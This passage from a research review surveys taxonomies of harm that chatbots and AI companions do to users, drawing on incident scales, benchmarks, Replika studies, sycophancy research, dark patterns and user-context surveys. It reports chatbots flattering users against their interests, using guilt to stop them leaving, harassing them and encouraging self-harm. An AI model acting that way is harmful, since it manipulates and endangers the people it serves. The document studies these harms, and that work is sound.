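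These levels are useful for comparing a chatbot with a failing power grid, but they are coarse for individual users. If a retired teacher loses $9,000 by following a chatbot's advice, the loss counts as negligible on this scale. If a thousand people each lose $9,000, the total is $9 million and the rating rises to level 3, although no one has lost more than the teacher did. The scale combines how badly each person is hurt with how many people are affected. Hoffmann and Frase had planned to add severity and spread to their framework as separate dimensions.

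### How a language model assigns the ratings

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original rating tool, which used the language model Claude Sonnet in two steps. The model first summarised the reports of an incident and identified the types of harm in them. In a separate request, it then rated the severity of each. For this second step, Mylius gave the model only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong classifications. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision, so that a person could look for the mistake when a rating seemed wrong.

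Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. Differences were more common in categories defined in words than in those defined by numbers, which is a concern for categories such as psychological harm. Mylius does not treat the levels as equivalent across categories, so a 3 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

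The company Arcola AI now runs the rating system. The system's "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type. A "negligible" rating for psychological harm may therefore mean that the user was unharmed or that the journalist didn't ask about this type of harm.

### Harms that never become incidents

The model can only rate cases that someone has reported. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combines records from three incident databases, an incident is one harmful event or one continuous episode. The invented 15-year-old's months of talking to a companion could count as one episode, but a boy who sleeps badly is unlikely to make the news. If a million users each lose half an hour's sleep, there may be no event to report. The MIT initiative acknowledges that its scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs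 to AI.

News coverage makes this worse. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases based on news tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent chronic ones. In the tracker data that Giudici and colleagues used, only 42 of 1,498 incidents were classified under human-computer interaction, compared with 567 under malicious actors. These figures do not measure how common the two kinds of harm are among users.

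One database entry can represent anything from one person to many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the entries concerned individuals, while others described safety tests or drew on broader statements, including one from OpenAI about its users. The estimate counts conversations in which chatbots responded in these ways, and the number of people who hurt themselves could be far smaller.

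*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for ongoing, low-severity harms across large populations. The paper tests a set of rules for deciding which incidents need an international response, using ten cases and severity levels from MIT. One case, psychological harm from chatbots, included an OpenAI disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania.

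This case did not reach level 4 in any single category, because the definitions of the levels did not include distress or emotional dependence. It reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no rule for adding them up. It qualified for escalation when Gomez and colleagues treated the interactions as a cluster and assessed their combined severity.

But an alarm triggered by a harm that is always present would never stop. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest watching for abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, much as banks compare fraud losses with a tolerated level. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI's "risk factors" only partly overlap with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures in conversations with its chatbot Claude.

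### A list for clinical use

Steenstra and Bickmore (2025) designed *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* for chatbots that act as therapists, a role that requires noticing trouble before it becomes an incident. They drafted the taxonomy from research on psychotherapy risks, then revised it after interviewing ten psychology professionals and a lawyer who specialises in healthcare malpractice.

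Unintended harm in therapy ranges from what the interviewees called "bruises", such as feeling judged, to "cuts", such as worsening symptoms or dropping out of treatment. They said harm is hard to identify because good therapy can be unpleasant. A patient may have to talk about painful memories and feel worse before feeling better. A single upsetting conversation is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has done anything wrong.

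Steenstra and Bickmore sort first by urgency. "Immediate risk" covers situations such as acute psychosis or a patient who expresses suicidal intent and has a plan and the means. A chatbot should recognise these from the conversation, recommend emergency help and alert a human supervisor. "Potential risk" covers slower deterioration, in four subcategories:

- worsening symptoms, new symptoms or harmful ways of coping
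- destabilisation, or feeling overwhelmed by the therapy
- damage to the relationship with the therapist, including mistrust and over-dependence
- reduced engagement, or signs that the patient may leave therapy early

The last subcategory depends on the clinical purpose. Someone who talks to an AI companion less each week may be getting over an unhealthy attachment, but the same decline during a course of therapy is a warning sign.

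An evaluator looks for potential risks by scoring features of the patient's state, such as hopelessness, from 1 to 10 and comparing the scores with the patient's usual level. Steenstra and Bickmore suggest that a change of more than one point could signal a risk, though they have not yet set thresholds from data. A patient whose hopelessness rises from 3 to 5 would be flagged, but one who stays at 8 would be flagged only if something in the conversation suggested immediate danger.

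Because the baseline is historical, a warning does not show that the chatbot made the patient worse. This hardly matters for a warning system, since a supervisor would want to know about the patient whatever the cause. But it would be a mistake to report the number of warnings as the number of patients the chatbot harmed.

### Categories that describe text

Companies can also test chatbots with benchmarks, standard sets of prompts and rules for scoring the replies. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, present a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association whose board includes companies and academics. It has 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

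- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy
- contextual hazards, which are acceptable in some products but not others: sexual content and specialised advice

MLCommons's current family of benchmarks still has 12 hazard categories. It also includes tests of "jailbreaks", or attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

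Each category contains chatbot replies, not people, although several of these names could appear in a list of outcomes. In version 1.0, the official test sends a chatbot 12,000 separate prompts, and a group of language models checks whether each reply breaks the rules. Ghosh and colleagues state that the taxonomy was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm. In incident research, "hazard" can also mean an event that could plausibly lead to harm, as it does in *Whose Risks Count?*

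The rules do not always separate harmful replies from harmless ones. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, evaluators check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy. A reply that gave the wrong dose of a medicine would pass in this category if it included a disclaimer, and sound advice would fail without one. In the suicide category, a reply fails if it enables, encourages or endorses self-harm, so a cheerful reply that ignored a suicidal message would presumably pass.

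None of the 12 categories covers a companion chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it is lonely without him. Version 1.0 would be unlikely to detect the effect of such messages anyway, because it tests one prompt and one reply at a time. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the cumulative effects of repeated use and hazards that emerge in longer conversations.

Classifying text has the practical advantage that a company can repeat the test on every new version of its chatbot before anyone uses it. Learning whether a new version was making users lonelier would take months.

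| Scheme | Purpose | Unit classified | Sorting rule | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markham and colleagues | Survey the harms to individual users | A harm described in journalism or research | Mostly area of life | 11 |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Make data on AI harm comparable | A harm linked to an AI system's behaviour | Whether others can observe it, then what is damaged | 10 suggested, plus "other" |
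| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Find patterns in reported incidents | An incident | Mostly what is damaged, then severity | 13, with five levels each |
| Steenstra and Bickmore | Evaluate AI therapists | A danger sign or a change in the patient's state | Urgency, then type of deterioration | 2, one with four subcategories |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Compare the safety of chatbots | One reply to one prompt | Type of hazardous content | 12, in three groups |

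### Severity, duration and reversibility

None of these categories alone determines how bad a harm is. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website, treats a harm's type and severity as separate things to define, along with dimensions such as scope and geographic scale. For a chatbot user, it also matters how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed.

The formula H = W(baseline) − W(actual) can show how severity, duration and reversibility differ. Suppose we could measure H(t), the value of H at each time t. Severity is how large H(t) becomes, and duration is how long it stays above zero. The harm is reversible if something could bring H(t) back to zero, even if nothing has yet done so.

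Severity, duration and reversibility can vary independently. A woman panics when a chatbot tells her that a mole is certainly cancer, and recovers the next day when a doctor reassures her. Her distress is severe but brief and reversible. The boy who talks to his companion every night suffers much less on any one night, but for months. If he stops, his sleep may recover within weeks, but a friend who has given up on him may never come back. If a company leaks someone's mildly embarrassing conversations, the harm may be small, but it is irreversible because other people have already read them.

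Published scales often combine these dimensions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated how much harm a wrong medical decision could do, using World Health Organization categories: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The definition of "severe" refers to major medical intervention, shortened life expectancy, and permanent or long-term harm. These often occur together in a hospital, but ten years of mild loneliness would be long-term without requiring medical intervention.

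The scale MIT FutureTech published accounts for reversibility in environmental harm, where minor, reversible damage is level 1 and irreversible loss of habitat is level 4. It does not account for reversibility in physical harm, so a broken arm that heals and permanent paralysis could both be level 2, as injuries without loss of life.

Gomez and colleagues make irreversibility a separate criterion and ask whether people can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical system and restore society to its earlier state. These questions suit a cyberattack better than a person recovering from a delusion. Gomez and colleagues treat duration as part of severity and reversibility, whereas Khan and Prithula discuss irreversibility and duration separately.

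Both dimensions also take time to observe. A news report written a week after a user goes into hospital can describe how badly he was hurt, but someone would have to contact him a year later to find out whether he had recovered. Incident databases add later developments to a case, such as lawsuits, fines and product recalls, but a user's recovery is less likely to make the news.

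## What do chatbots and their designs do that leads to harm?

Mechanisms are easier to study than lasting outcomes because conversations with chatbots leave a written record, while few people track whether a user recovered. The mechanism can be a single reply, such as a companion chatbot telling a user he is worthless, which may be enough to hurt him. One message telling him he is right probably won't hurt him, but several hundred might. Other mechanisms don't appear in the conversation, such as a default setting that lets the company keep every message.

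### Harmful replies

The 13 harmful behaviours in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* come from material that Replika users posted on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023, mostly screenshots. The researchers extracted the text and assembled 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, each with the post that accompanied it. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and the language model GPT-4o coded the rest. They found harmful behaviour in 29.3% of the excerpts and sorted it into six categories:

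- harassment and violence (34.3% of harmful instances), such as sexual advances that continue after the user says no
- relational transgression (25.9%), which means breaking the expected rules of a relationship
- misinformation and disinformation (18.7%), including false claims about Replika itself
- verbal abuse and hate (9.4%)
- substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%), where Replika encourages these or makes light of them
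- privacy violations (4.1%), where Replika spies on the user or implies that it does

The concept of relational transgression comes from research on human couples and friends, and includes disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. One user told Replika that their daughter was being bullied, and Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to go back to work. The user was furious. They relied on Replika for sympathy, so the reply felt like a betrayal rather than the malfunction it would be in a search engine.

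The percentages are shares of replies, not of people harmed. The researchers recorded "actual harm" when users reported harm or expressed feelings such as fear or anger, and "potential harm" when a reply could have had bad consequences but nobody mentioned any. The percentages aren't weighted by severity, so a Replika reply calling the French Open a golf tournament and an encouraging reply to someone planning suicide each count as one instance.

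### Four roles for the chatbot

The same study assigns the chatbot one of four roles, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part.

| | The chatbot takes part directly | The chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot starts it** | *Perpetrator*: Replika tells a user, "You're a failure" | *Instigator*: Replika brings up smoking and says it has always thought it was cool |
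| **The user starts it** | *Facilitator*: a user wants to drink heavily, and Replika says it would be a pleasure to help | *Enabler*: a user praises the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, and Replika replies, "I love him too" |

The researchers hold developers most responsible when the chatbot is a perpetrator. When it is an instigator, they focus on the design choices that prompted the behaviour, and when it is a facilitator or enabler, they focus on the company's failure to build safeguards. The remedies also depend on the chatbot's role. A company might stop its chatbot from insulting people by cleaning up the training data, but it can stop the chatbot from going along with a user's plan only if it detects the plan.

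The enabler role also covers chatbots that fail to discourage or correct the user, so it includes a chatbot that misses a user's suicidal message.

The distinction between facilitator and enabler is hard to apply. Replika could not physically give anyone a drink, so its offer to help was only encouragement, which defines an enabler. The researchers also give frequencies for the 13 behaviours but not for the roles, so we don't learn whether Replika started harmful behaviour more often than it went along with it.

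### What screenshots can show

A screenshot is good evidence that Replika produced a particular sentence. It usually also shows the user's next message, and the accompanying post may explain how the user felt. Surveys and interviews depend on people remembering what was said and how they felt.

Screenshots are much weaker evidence of who started the exchange, because the user decides where the excerpt begins. Someone could steer a role-play towards violence and post only the last few messages, in which Replika would look like the perpetrator. This is a realistic worry because members of the forum had a popular challenge in which they gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do.

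People also tend to post what is shocking or funny, so the 29.3% is a poor measure of how often Replika behaved badly in ordinary use. It may also be too high as a share of the posts. The two human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of their 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or about 23%, which suggests that GPT-4o applied the categories more broadly to the rest. The data end in March 2023, so they cover a much older version of Replika than the one people use now.

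A screenshot may contain an insult and an angry answer, but not whether the user forgot about it by dinner.

### Sycophancy

Some replies do harm only as part of a pattern. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* proposes a category called "relational harm", meaning damage to a person's relationships or to their ability to form them. It suggests that a chatbot can damage this ability through abuse or through "algorithmic conformity", the habit of affirming whatever the user thinks. Abuse is easy to recognise in a single message, but conformity is harder to spot that way because each message may simply look kind.

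The more common name for this habit is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose the woman who confides in a chatbot instead of an unpleasant friend complains on Monday that a colleague interrupted her, and the chatbot says she deserved to be heard. On Wednesday she suspects the colleague of trying to push her out, and it tells her to trust her instincts. By Friday she has drafted a furious email to the whole department, and it praises her courage. The first reply was fine, and even the last might pass a safety test if the evaluator didn't see the earlier messages.

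The way companies train chatbots causes some of the harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model learns to agree with them even when they are wrong. Knox and colleagues cite research in which even carefully collected judgements from professional raters encouraged this sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that the company said had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

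Knox and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from "unconditional amiability", in which a companion always likes its user. A company could remove sycophancy from its chatbot and still leave it unconditionally amiable. Such a chatbot could warmly tell the woman not to send the email, but it would also stay warm if she swore at it every evening. Knox and colleagues suspect that this could make people less tolerant of friction with other humans.

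JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, describes an experiment on sycophancy with a representative sample of 3,000 people. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI found later conversations with humans more effortful and were less satisfied with their social lives. Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots, the experiment is better evidence that sycophancy causes harm than the chat logs of people who suffered delusions, which also contain a great deal of sycophancy.

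### Coding the user and the chatbot together

Whether agreement is a problem depends on what the chatbot agreed with. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each user message together with the chatbot's response, using its AI Companion Vulnerability-Response Taxonomy (AC-VRT).

| The user's message | The chatbot's response |
|---|---|
| S1: distress with an external cause | A1: setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere |
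| S2: internal distress | A2: expressing care |
| S3: seeking help with a personal struggle | A3: practical support, such as advice |
| S4: stating a significant belief | A4: asking a follow-up question |
| S5: none of these | A5: validating the user's feelings |
| | A6: agreeing with the user's belief |
| | A7: anything else |

Any message can go with any response, which gives 35 possible pairs. S2 followed by A5 may be ordinary comfort. S4 followed by A6 suggests sycophancy but doesn't prove it, because the user's belief may be true. For example, if a user says that night shifts are ruining her health, a chatbot that agrees may be giving her good advice.

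Chu and colleagues applied the scheme to about 47,000 messages. Users of Replika and Character.AI had donated 145 of the conversations. The other 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked each week for four weeks to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. From the labels, the researchers estimated each chatbot's "response policy":

π(a | s) = the probability that the chatbot gives response a when the user's latest message is of type s

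Chu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it, rather than counting how often each response followed each type of message. They first estimated how each response changed what the user was likely to say next. Then they searched for rewards that would make the chatbot's actual responses the most likely ones, and calculated π from those rewards. The rewards summarise behaviour but, as Chu and colleagues make clear, do not reveal what a company trained its model to do.

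In response to internal distress, GPT-4.1's probability of offering practical support was 0.25 higher than Character.AI's and 0.30 higher than Replika's. Replika's probability of asking a follow-up question was 0.22 higher than Character.AI's. These differences may partly reflect the people in each group, since some donated private conversations and others took part in an organised study. Character.AI's figures also average over many user-created characters.

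Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress was internal, it also increasingly set boundaries and referred people elsewhere rather than challenging what they said. A test of single replies would probably miss these changes, because the later replies need not be individually worse than the earlier ones.

Chu and colleagues see the trend as a loss of "corrective friction", the questions and disagreement that might interrupt a user's train of thought. Part of the trend may be harmless, because the chatbot remembered earlier sessions and may have needed to ask less by the fourth week. The language model that labelled the responses also found only about a third of those that human coders placed in A1, so the chatbots probably pushed back, set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often than the figures show.

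### Dark patterns in the product

Coding conversations, however carefully, misses what the product does outside them. The Replika study counted a joke about hiding a camera in someone's house as a privacy violation, but it would not have counted a company quietly storing every message for years, because that doesn't show up in a screenshot.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) look at the product as a whole in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Washington non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology. A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users into choices against their own interests, such as a cookie banner that takes one click to accept and five to refuse. The report lists 37 that could apply to chatbots, in five areas of concern. The numbers below count paired patterns separately.

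| Area of concern | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Meta AI promises to keep a tester's secret, although company staff may read chats |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Replika presents itself as "a companion that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Replika rewards users for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A companion app begs a departing user to stay |
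| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | 9 | Replika sends a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turn out to require a paid plan |

Joshi and colleagues started with dark patterns that other researchers had described in technologies such as shopping sites, games and social networks, rather than with people whom chatbots had harmed. They kept the patterns that could apply to a chatbot, worked out what form each might take, and looked for examples in current products. As a result, some of the names are odd. A chatbot has no endless feed, for example, so "infinite scrolling" refers to a reply that ends with yet another question or with a teaser about something the chatbot could reveal next.

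This method can identify a harmful practice before any chatbot company adopts it. Joshi and colleagues had not seen a chatbot company threaten to delete a companion's memories unless the user paid, but games have used similar threats. They also had no evidence of companies exploiting moments when users are vulnerable, for instance by showing advertisements to someone whose self-esteem is low. A regulator could ban both practices now, whereas an incident database would record them only after people had been harmed.

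The disadvantage is that a practice can be listed without evidence that it causes harm. Joshi and colleagues describe the effects on users as hypothetical, and some of the analogies are strained. When a user asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the size of the rooms and the budget, as an interior designer would. The report classifies this as "Privacy Zuckering", the practice of prompting people to share more than they intended, though it acknowledges that such questions can be helpful.

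The list also includes hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make confidently. A chatbot that invents a historical date isn't steering anyone towards a purchase or a longer conversation. Joshi and colleagues include such cases because they define dark patterns from the user's point of view, whether or not a designer intended them. This makes sense for a list of things that can go wrong, but "dark pattern" usually suggests that someone is to blame, and it may not be clear who is to blame for a hallucination.

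The total of 37 also depends on how finely one divides the patterns. "Default sharing" and "bad defaults" are in different areas, but the example for each is a company that keeps or uses conversations for training unless the user objects.

How chatbots respond when users say goodbye is one of the better-studied cases. Joshi and colleagues report research by De Freitas and colleagues on companions including Replika and Character.AI. In 37% of the conversations that users tried to end, the chatbot used guilt or the fear of missing out to keep them talking. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The finding doesn't show whether staying longer harmed users. Another ten minutes is harmless for most adults in their free time, but less so for a 15-year-old at one in the morning.

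Even a safety feature can contain a dark pattern. ChatGPT sometimes interrupts a long session to suggest a break. In the version Joshi and colleagues examined, "Keep chatting" was a large black button. The option to leave was small text that read "This was helpful", which didn't indicate what it did.

### From causes to traits to harms

Knox and colleagues draw a graph with causes on the left, traits of AI companions in the middle and harms on the right. Arrows from left to right mark the hypothesised links. They analyse four traits in detail and another fourteen briefly.

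One of the four is the absence of natural endpoints, which can leave users feeling too guilty to delete a companion. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but had come to care about it. The user suddenly realised that its existence depended on their conversations, wondered what would happen to it if they could no longer write, and could not face talking to it for about a day.

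The graph links this trait to five causes:

| Cause | How it could produce a companion with no ending |
|---|---|
| Digital nature | Software does not age or die |
| Commercial incentives | The company wants to keep its customers for good |
| Short product-design cycles | Designers have no time to study the later stages of a relationship |
| Serving users' immediate wishes | Users may not want an ending now, even if they would want one on reflection |
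| No established norms | Nobody expects a companion to come with a healthy way to leave |

In Knox and colleagues' graph, a user who cannot give up looking after the companion loses some autonomy. Caring for it may also take time away from other people and the physical world, worsening the user's human relationships and reducing other people's influence on the user. Knox and colleagues expect these losses to reduce emotional well-being. The user may also keep paying for a subscription out of loyalty.

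The graph is useful for deciding where to intervene. Commercial incentives, short design cycles and the lack of norms are also among the suggested causes of two other traits: "high attachment anxiety", which makes a companion needy and jealous, and vulnerability to "sunsetting", when a company discontinues a product that people have bonded with. If the arrows are right, changing one of these shared causes would weaken several traits at once, while writing a good ending for one companion would address only one trait.

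Reducing one harmful trait can make another worse. A companion designed to die at a set time would spare its user an endless commitment, but could cause the same grief as a discontinued product. Some users mourned when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface, and children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchis, small digital pets, died of neglect. Knox and colleagues prefer a gentler ending that some Tamagotchis had, in which the pet grew up, found a partner and left home.

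The graph has no loops, so it leaves out a plausible way for harm to grow. A man who sees less of his friends may lean more on his companion chatbot, and then see even less of them. Knox and colleagues say they gave little attention to arrows running backwards or between items in the same column. The graph also has no column for the user's circumstances, so it cannot explain why one person agonises over deleting a Replika and another does it in seconds.

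Some causal links would be much easier to test than others. Researchers could randomly give new users a companion chatbot with or without a built-in ending, then compare the two groups' guilt and contact with friends a year later. The effects of a company's business model would be harder to test, because researchers could hardly assign business models at random.

### The text, the relationship or the business model?

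Suppose a companion chatbot tells the hypothetical 15-year-old, late at night, that it is lonely without him. The harmful thing could be the sentence itself, the attachment that months of such sentences have built, or the company's reasons for wanting him back every night. People who disagree about which of these is harmful will also disagree about who should act.

If the harm comes from what the chatbot says, preventing it is mainly the job of the developers who train the model and test its replies. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* recommends auditing training data and detecting harmful exchanges as they happen. This lets a company act before anyone gets hurt, and it is fairly clear whom to blame if it doesn't. But the approach works best for insults and threats, because a filter strict enough to block every sentence in the woman's week of flattery would also block many ordinary kind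 messages.

The same study describes harm as something the user and the chatbot create together, and Chu and colleagues argue that nobody can assess safety from individual responses alone. On this view, a company has to monitor how conversations develop over weeks, and the people who control memory and session length matter as much as those who train the model. Parents and clinicians may also have a role.

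A company could shift the blame to a lonely teenager by calling harm a joint product. The four roles offer some protection against this, because even where the user started the behaviour, the company may be responsible for a chatbot that helped with it or did nothing.

Others look to the business model. Joshi and colleagues quote Colin Gray, who researches dark patterns and argues that they can emerge from the way business models, users' goals, interfaces and human limitations interact. If a company earns more when people stay longer, removing one manipulative feature may achieve little, because the company still has a reason to invent another. In that case, executives, investors and regulators are the ones who need to act.

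Commercial incentives can't fully explain these faults. Sycophancy appears even when the raters are professionals with no stake in a company's revenue, and JCOTS describes hallucination as intrinsic to the technology, so a charity's chatbot could have both. Business models also create different incentives. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it gains nothing directly from longer conversations, but it does gain if users feel unable to cancel. A company that sells advertising also has a reason to want longer conversations.

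In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) object to the chat format itself. A search engine returns a range of sources, while a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer without showing the choices behind it. It also refers to itself as "I", and people respond to it as they would to a competent conversation partner, even when they know it is a machine. Because everything happens in the same window, a student who came for homework help can gradually end up discussing her despair.

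Ghosh and colleagues distinguish three layers at which harm can arise: the model, the interface and the wider deployment, which includes effects on jobs and the environment. They propose four kinds of remedy:

- tools that people do not talk to, such as visual editors and sliders
- modular systems, made of separate parts that users can inspect and replace
- chatbots that offer several answers and explain them
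- policy, including rules on what governments buy and fund

A student using a homework tool without a chat window could not drift into conversation about other things. If this argument is right, investors and public bodies make some of the most important decisions when they choose which kinds of product to fund, before anyone trains a model to be safe.

The argument is less convincing for companion chatbots, because the lonely man wants someone to talk to and a slider wouldn't help him. Ghosh and colleagues write mainly about general-purpose chatbots, and they accept that conversation suits some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities. They object to making it the standard way of using AI. They also compare five classes of AI system, and rate only chatbots built on language models as strongly associated with every type of harm they consider. These ratings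 summarise the team's own analysis, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

### How good is the evidence on design?

All of these positions assume that design affects what happens to users. JCOTS reviewed the research and found little evidence of population-wide causal links between design features and emotional or relational harms. Many studies use small or unrepresentative samples and last only days or weeks. Products also change quickly, so a result from 2022 may not apply to the same chatbot in 2024. Outside the laboratory, researchers struggle to separate a chatbot's effects from other influences in a person's life.

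JCOTS links seven design features to the harms they may contribute to. It links features that make a chatbot seem human, such as simulated emotions, to five of its six types of harm. It links sycophancy to three: delusions, the loss of human relationships or social skills, and encouragement of violence or self-harm.

Some of these links are partly true by definition. For example, the feature "weak disengagement mechanisms" makes it hard or uncomfortable to end a conversation, and the description of the harm "emotional manipulation or exploitation" includes finding it difficult to disengage. A study could hardly fail to find a connection between them. The list of features also overlaps heavily with the dark patterns of Joshi and colleagues. JCOTS quotes their report, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

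The evidence is better for individual steps toward harm. The farewell research links guilt-inducing messages to longer conversations, and the experiment with 3,000 people links sycophancy to lower satisfaction with human company. Neither tracked whether anyone went on to lose a friendship or have a breakdown. JCOTS also cites a test of 25 chatbots on simulated adolescent health crises. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots only 22.2% of the time. Since both kinds of product run on language models, the gap suggests that companies' choices affect what a chatbot says in an emergency. The test involved no real adolescents, so it could not measure how the replies would affect them.

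Companies can best fill the gap because they control the features and hold the records of what people do next. JCOTS complains that they guard this information closely, and it doesn't think lawmakers should wait for conclusive proof. It weighs the risk of untested rules against the risk of letting serious harm accumulate, as it believes happened with social media, and favours legislation. It also wants the law to require companies to report incidents and assess risks, so lawmakers can check whether the rules are working.

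## How do a user's circumstances change the harm?

Knox and colleagues' graph of how AI companions cause harm leaves out the user's circumstances. Chandra and colleagues studied those circumstances by collecting accounts from people who believed a chatbot had hurt them.

### A taxonomy built from bad experiences

In the summer of 2024, Chandra and colleagues surveyed 283 adults who had experienced mental health problems. Nearly all came from UserTesting, a platform that pays people to comment on products. The researchers asked them to describe the last time a chatbot had affected them badly, including the situation, what the chatbot did, how it affected them and for how long. Participants could describe up to three episodes. The researchers discarded seven incomprehensible or irrelevant accounts, which left 290 from 279 people.

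The researchers sorted the accounts into categories, discussing them until they agreed. They also held three workshops with seven members of an advisory board on technology and mental health, all of whom had lived with mental health problems. The workshops led the researchers to revise the categories and produced suggestions for safer design. The finished taxonomy has 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts.

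| List | Group | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaviours | Harmful or inappropriate content | 7 | Diet plans for someone with an eating disorder |
| | Manipulation and psychological control | 3 | Pressing its own account until the user doubts their memory |
| | Violations of trust and safety | 3 | Refusing to answer |
| | Inappropriate delivery | 6 | A condescending tone about the user's religion |
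| Psychological impacts | On interaction with AI | 5 | Preferring chatbots to people |
| | On the user's behaviour | 4 | Withdrawing from social life |
| | Negative emotions | 5 | Feeling unsupported |
| | On identity and self-perception | 4 | Feeling ashamed as a parent |
| | On psychological safety | 2 | Feeling watched |
| | On mental health | 1 | An existing condition gets worse |
| Contexts | Individual | 5 | Being unable to afford therapy |
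| | Psychological | 5 | Living with anxiety |
| | Context of use | 5 | Looking for companionship |

In 51% of the accounts the experience interfered with the person's daily activities, and in about 7% it did so significantly or stopped them altogether. The effects didn't persist in 14% of cases, lasted a few days in 34%, a few weeks in 28%, and months or longer in 24%. Participants felt the effect immediately in 83% of cases. The survey's design may have raised this figure, since someone trying to remember the last time a chatbot upset them will more readily think of one bad reply than of a slow loss of contact with friends.

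Sometimes a small fault had serious effects. One participant asked for help with a CV while looking for work, and the chatbot left out important information. The frustration set off a depressive episode with days of suicidal thoughts. Someone who coded only the conversation would have recorded an incomplete answer and missed the depressive episode.

These percentages don't describe chatbot users in general, because people could take part only if a chatbot had already affected them badly. Participants also judged the cause themselves, and someone who is out of work and depressed may misjudge how much a chatbot contributed. About 70% of the accounts concerned ChatGPT and only 8% concerned Replika or Character.AI, so they are better evidence about bad advice than about companionship. The models involved are now more than two years old. Chandra and colleagues add that people without mental health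 conditions might have had a different perspective.

The survey also can't establish how much any circumstance matters. To find out, researchers would have to compare people in the same circumstances with and without the mechanism:

effect in context c = P(outcome | mechanism, c) − P(outcome | no mechanism, c)

In an invented example, 30% of isolated users who receive guilt-inducing messages sleep badly, compared with 20% of isolated users who don't. Among users with plenty of friends, the figures are 6% and 5%. The messages therefore add 10 percentage points for isolated users and 1 for the others. Someone who compared only the 30% with the 6% would attribute the whole 24-point gap to the messages, although the two groups differ by 15 points without them. Chandra and colleagues surveyed only people with bad outcomes, so they could not estimate any of the four percentages.

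It is not always clear whether something is a circumstance or an impact. One context is how much control people feel they have over their lives, and the example is a participant who was "too addicted" to using AI for schoolwork. But over-reliance is also one of the 21 impacts.

### The same fault, two users

Chandra and colleagues combined survey answers into short fictional stories to illustrate how a user's circumstances might change the harm. In one, John, who has ADHD, asks a chatbot how to cool off after an argument with his sister. It tells him to express his anger more directly. He sees that this is bad advice, ignores it and resolves to be more careful with chatbots. In another, Leah has struggled for months with stress and her body image. Alone near midnight, she asks how to take back control of her life, and the chatbot suggests restricting her diet or exercising intensely for hours.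 She puts down her phone feeling lonelier.

Chandra and colleagues classify both replies as "providing harmful suggestions", but John's outcome as "erosion of trust" and Leah's as "physiological harm". The outcome labels don't fit the stories perfectly. Leah hasn't acted on the advice when her story ends, although one survey participant did follow a chatbot's advice to eat less and was harmed. John may even be better off, since the bad advice gives him a good reason to be warier next time.

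The two characters also receive different suggestions. Advice to restrict one's diet is probably more dangerous than advice to vent, whoever reads it. The stories therefore can't show how much of the difference in harm comes from the users.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) came closer by keeping the advice the same. They put questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals from those fields invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on their finances, social support, health and access to resources. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once as advice to a generic user and once as advice to a particular client.

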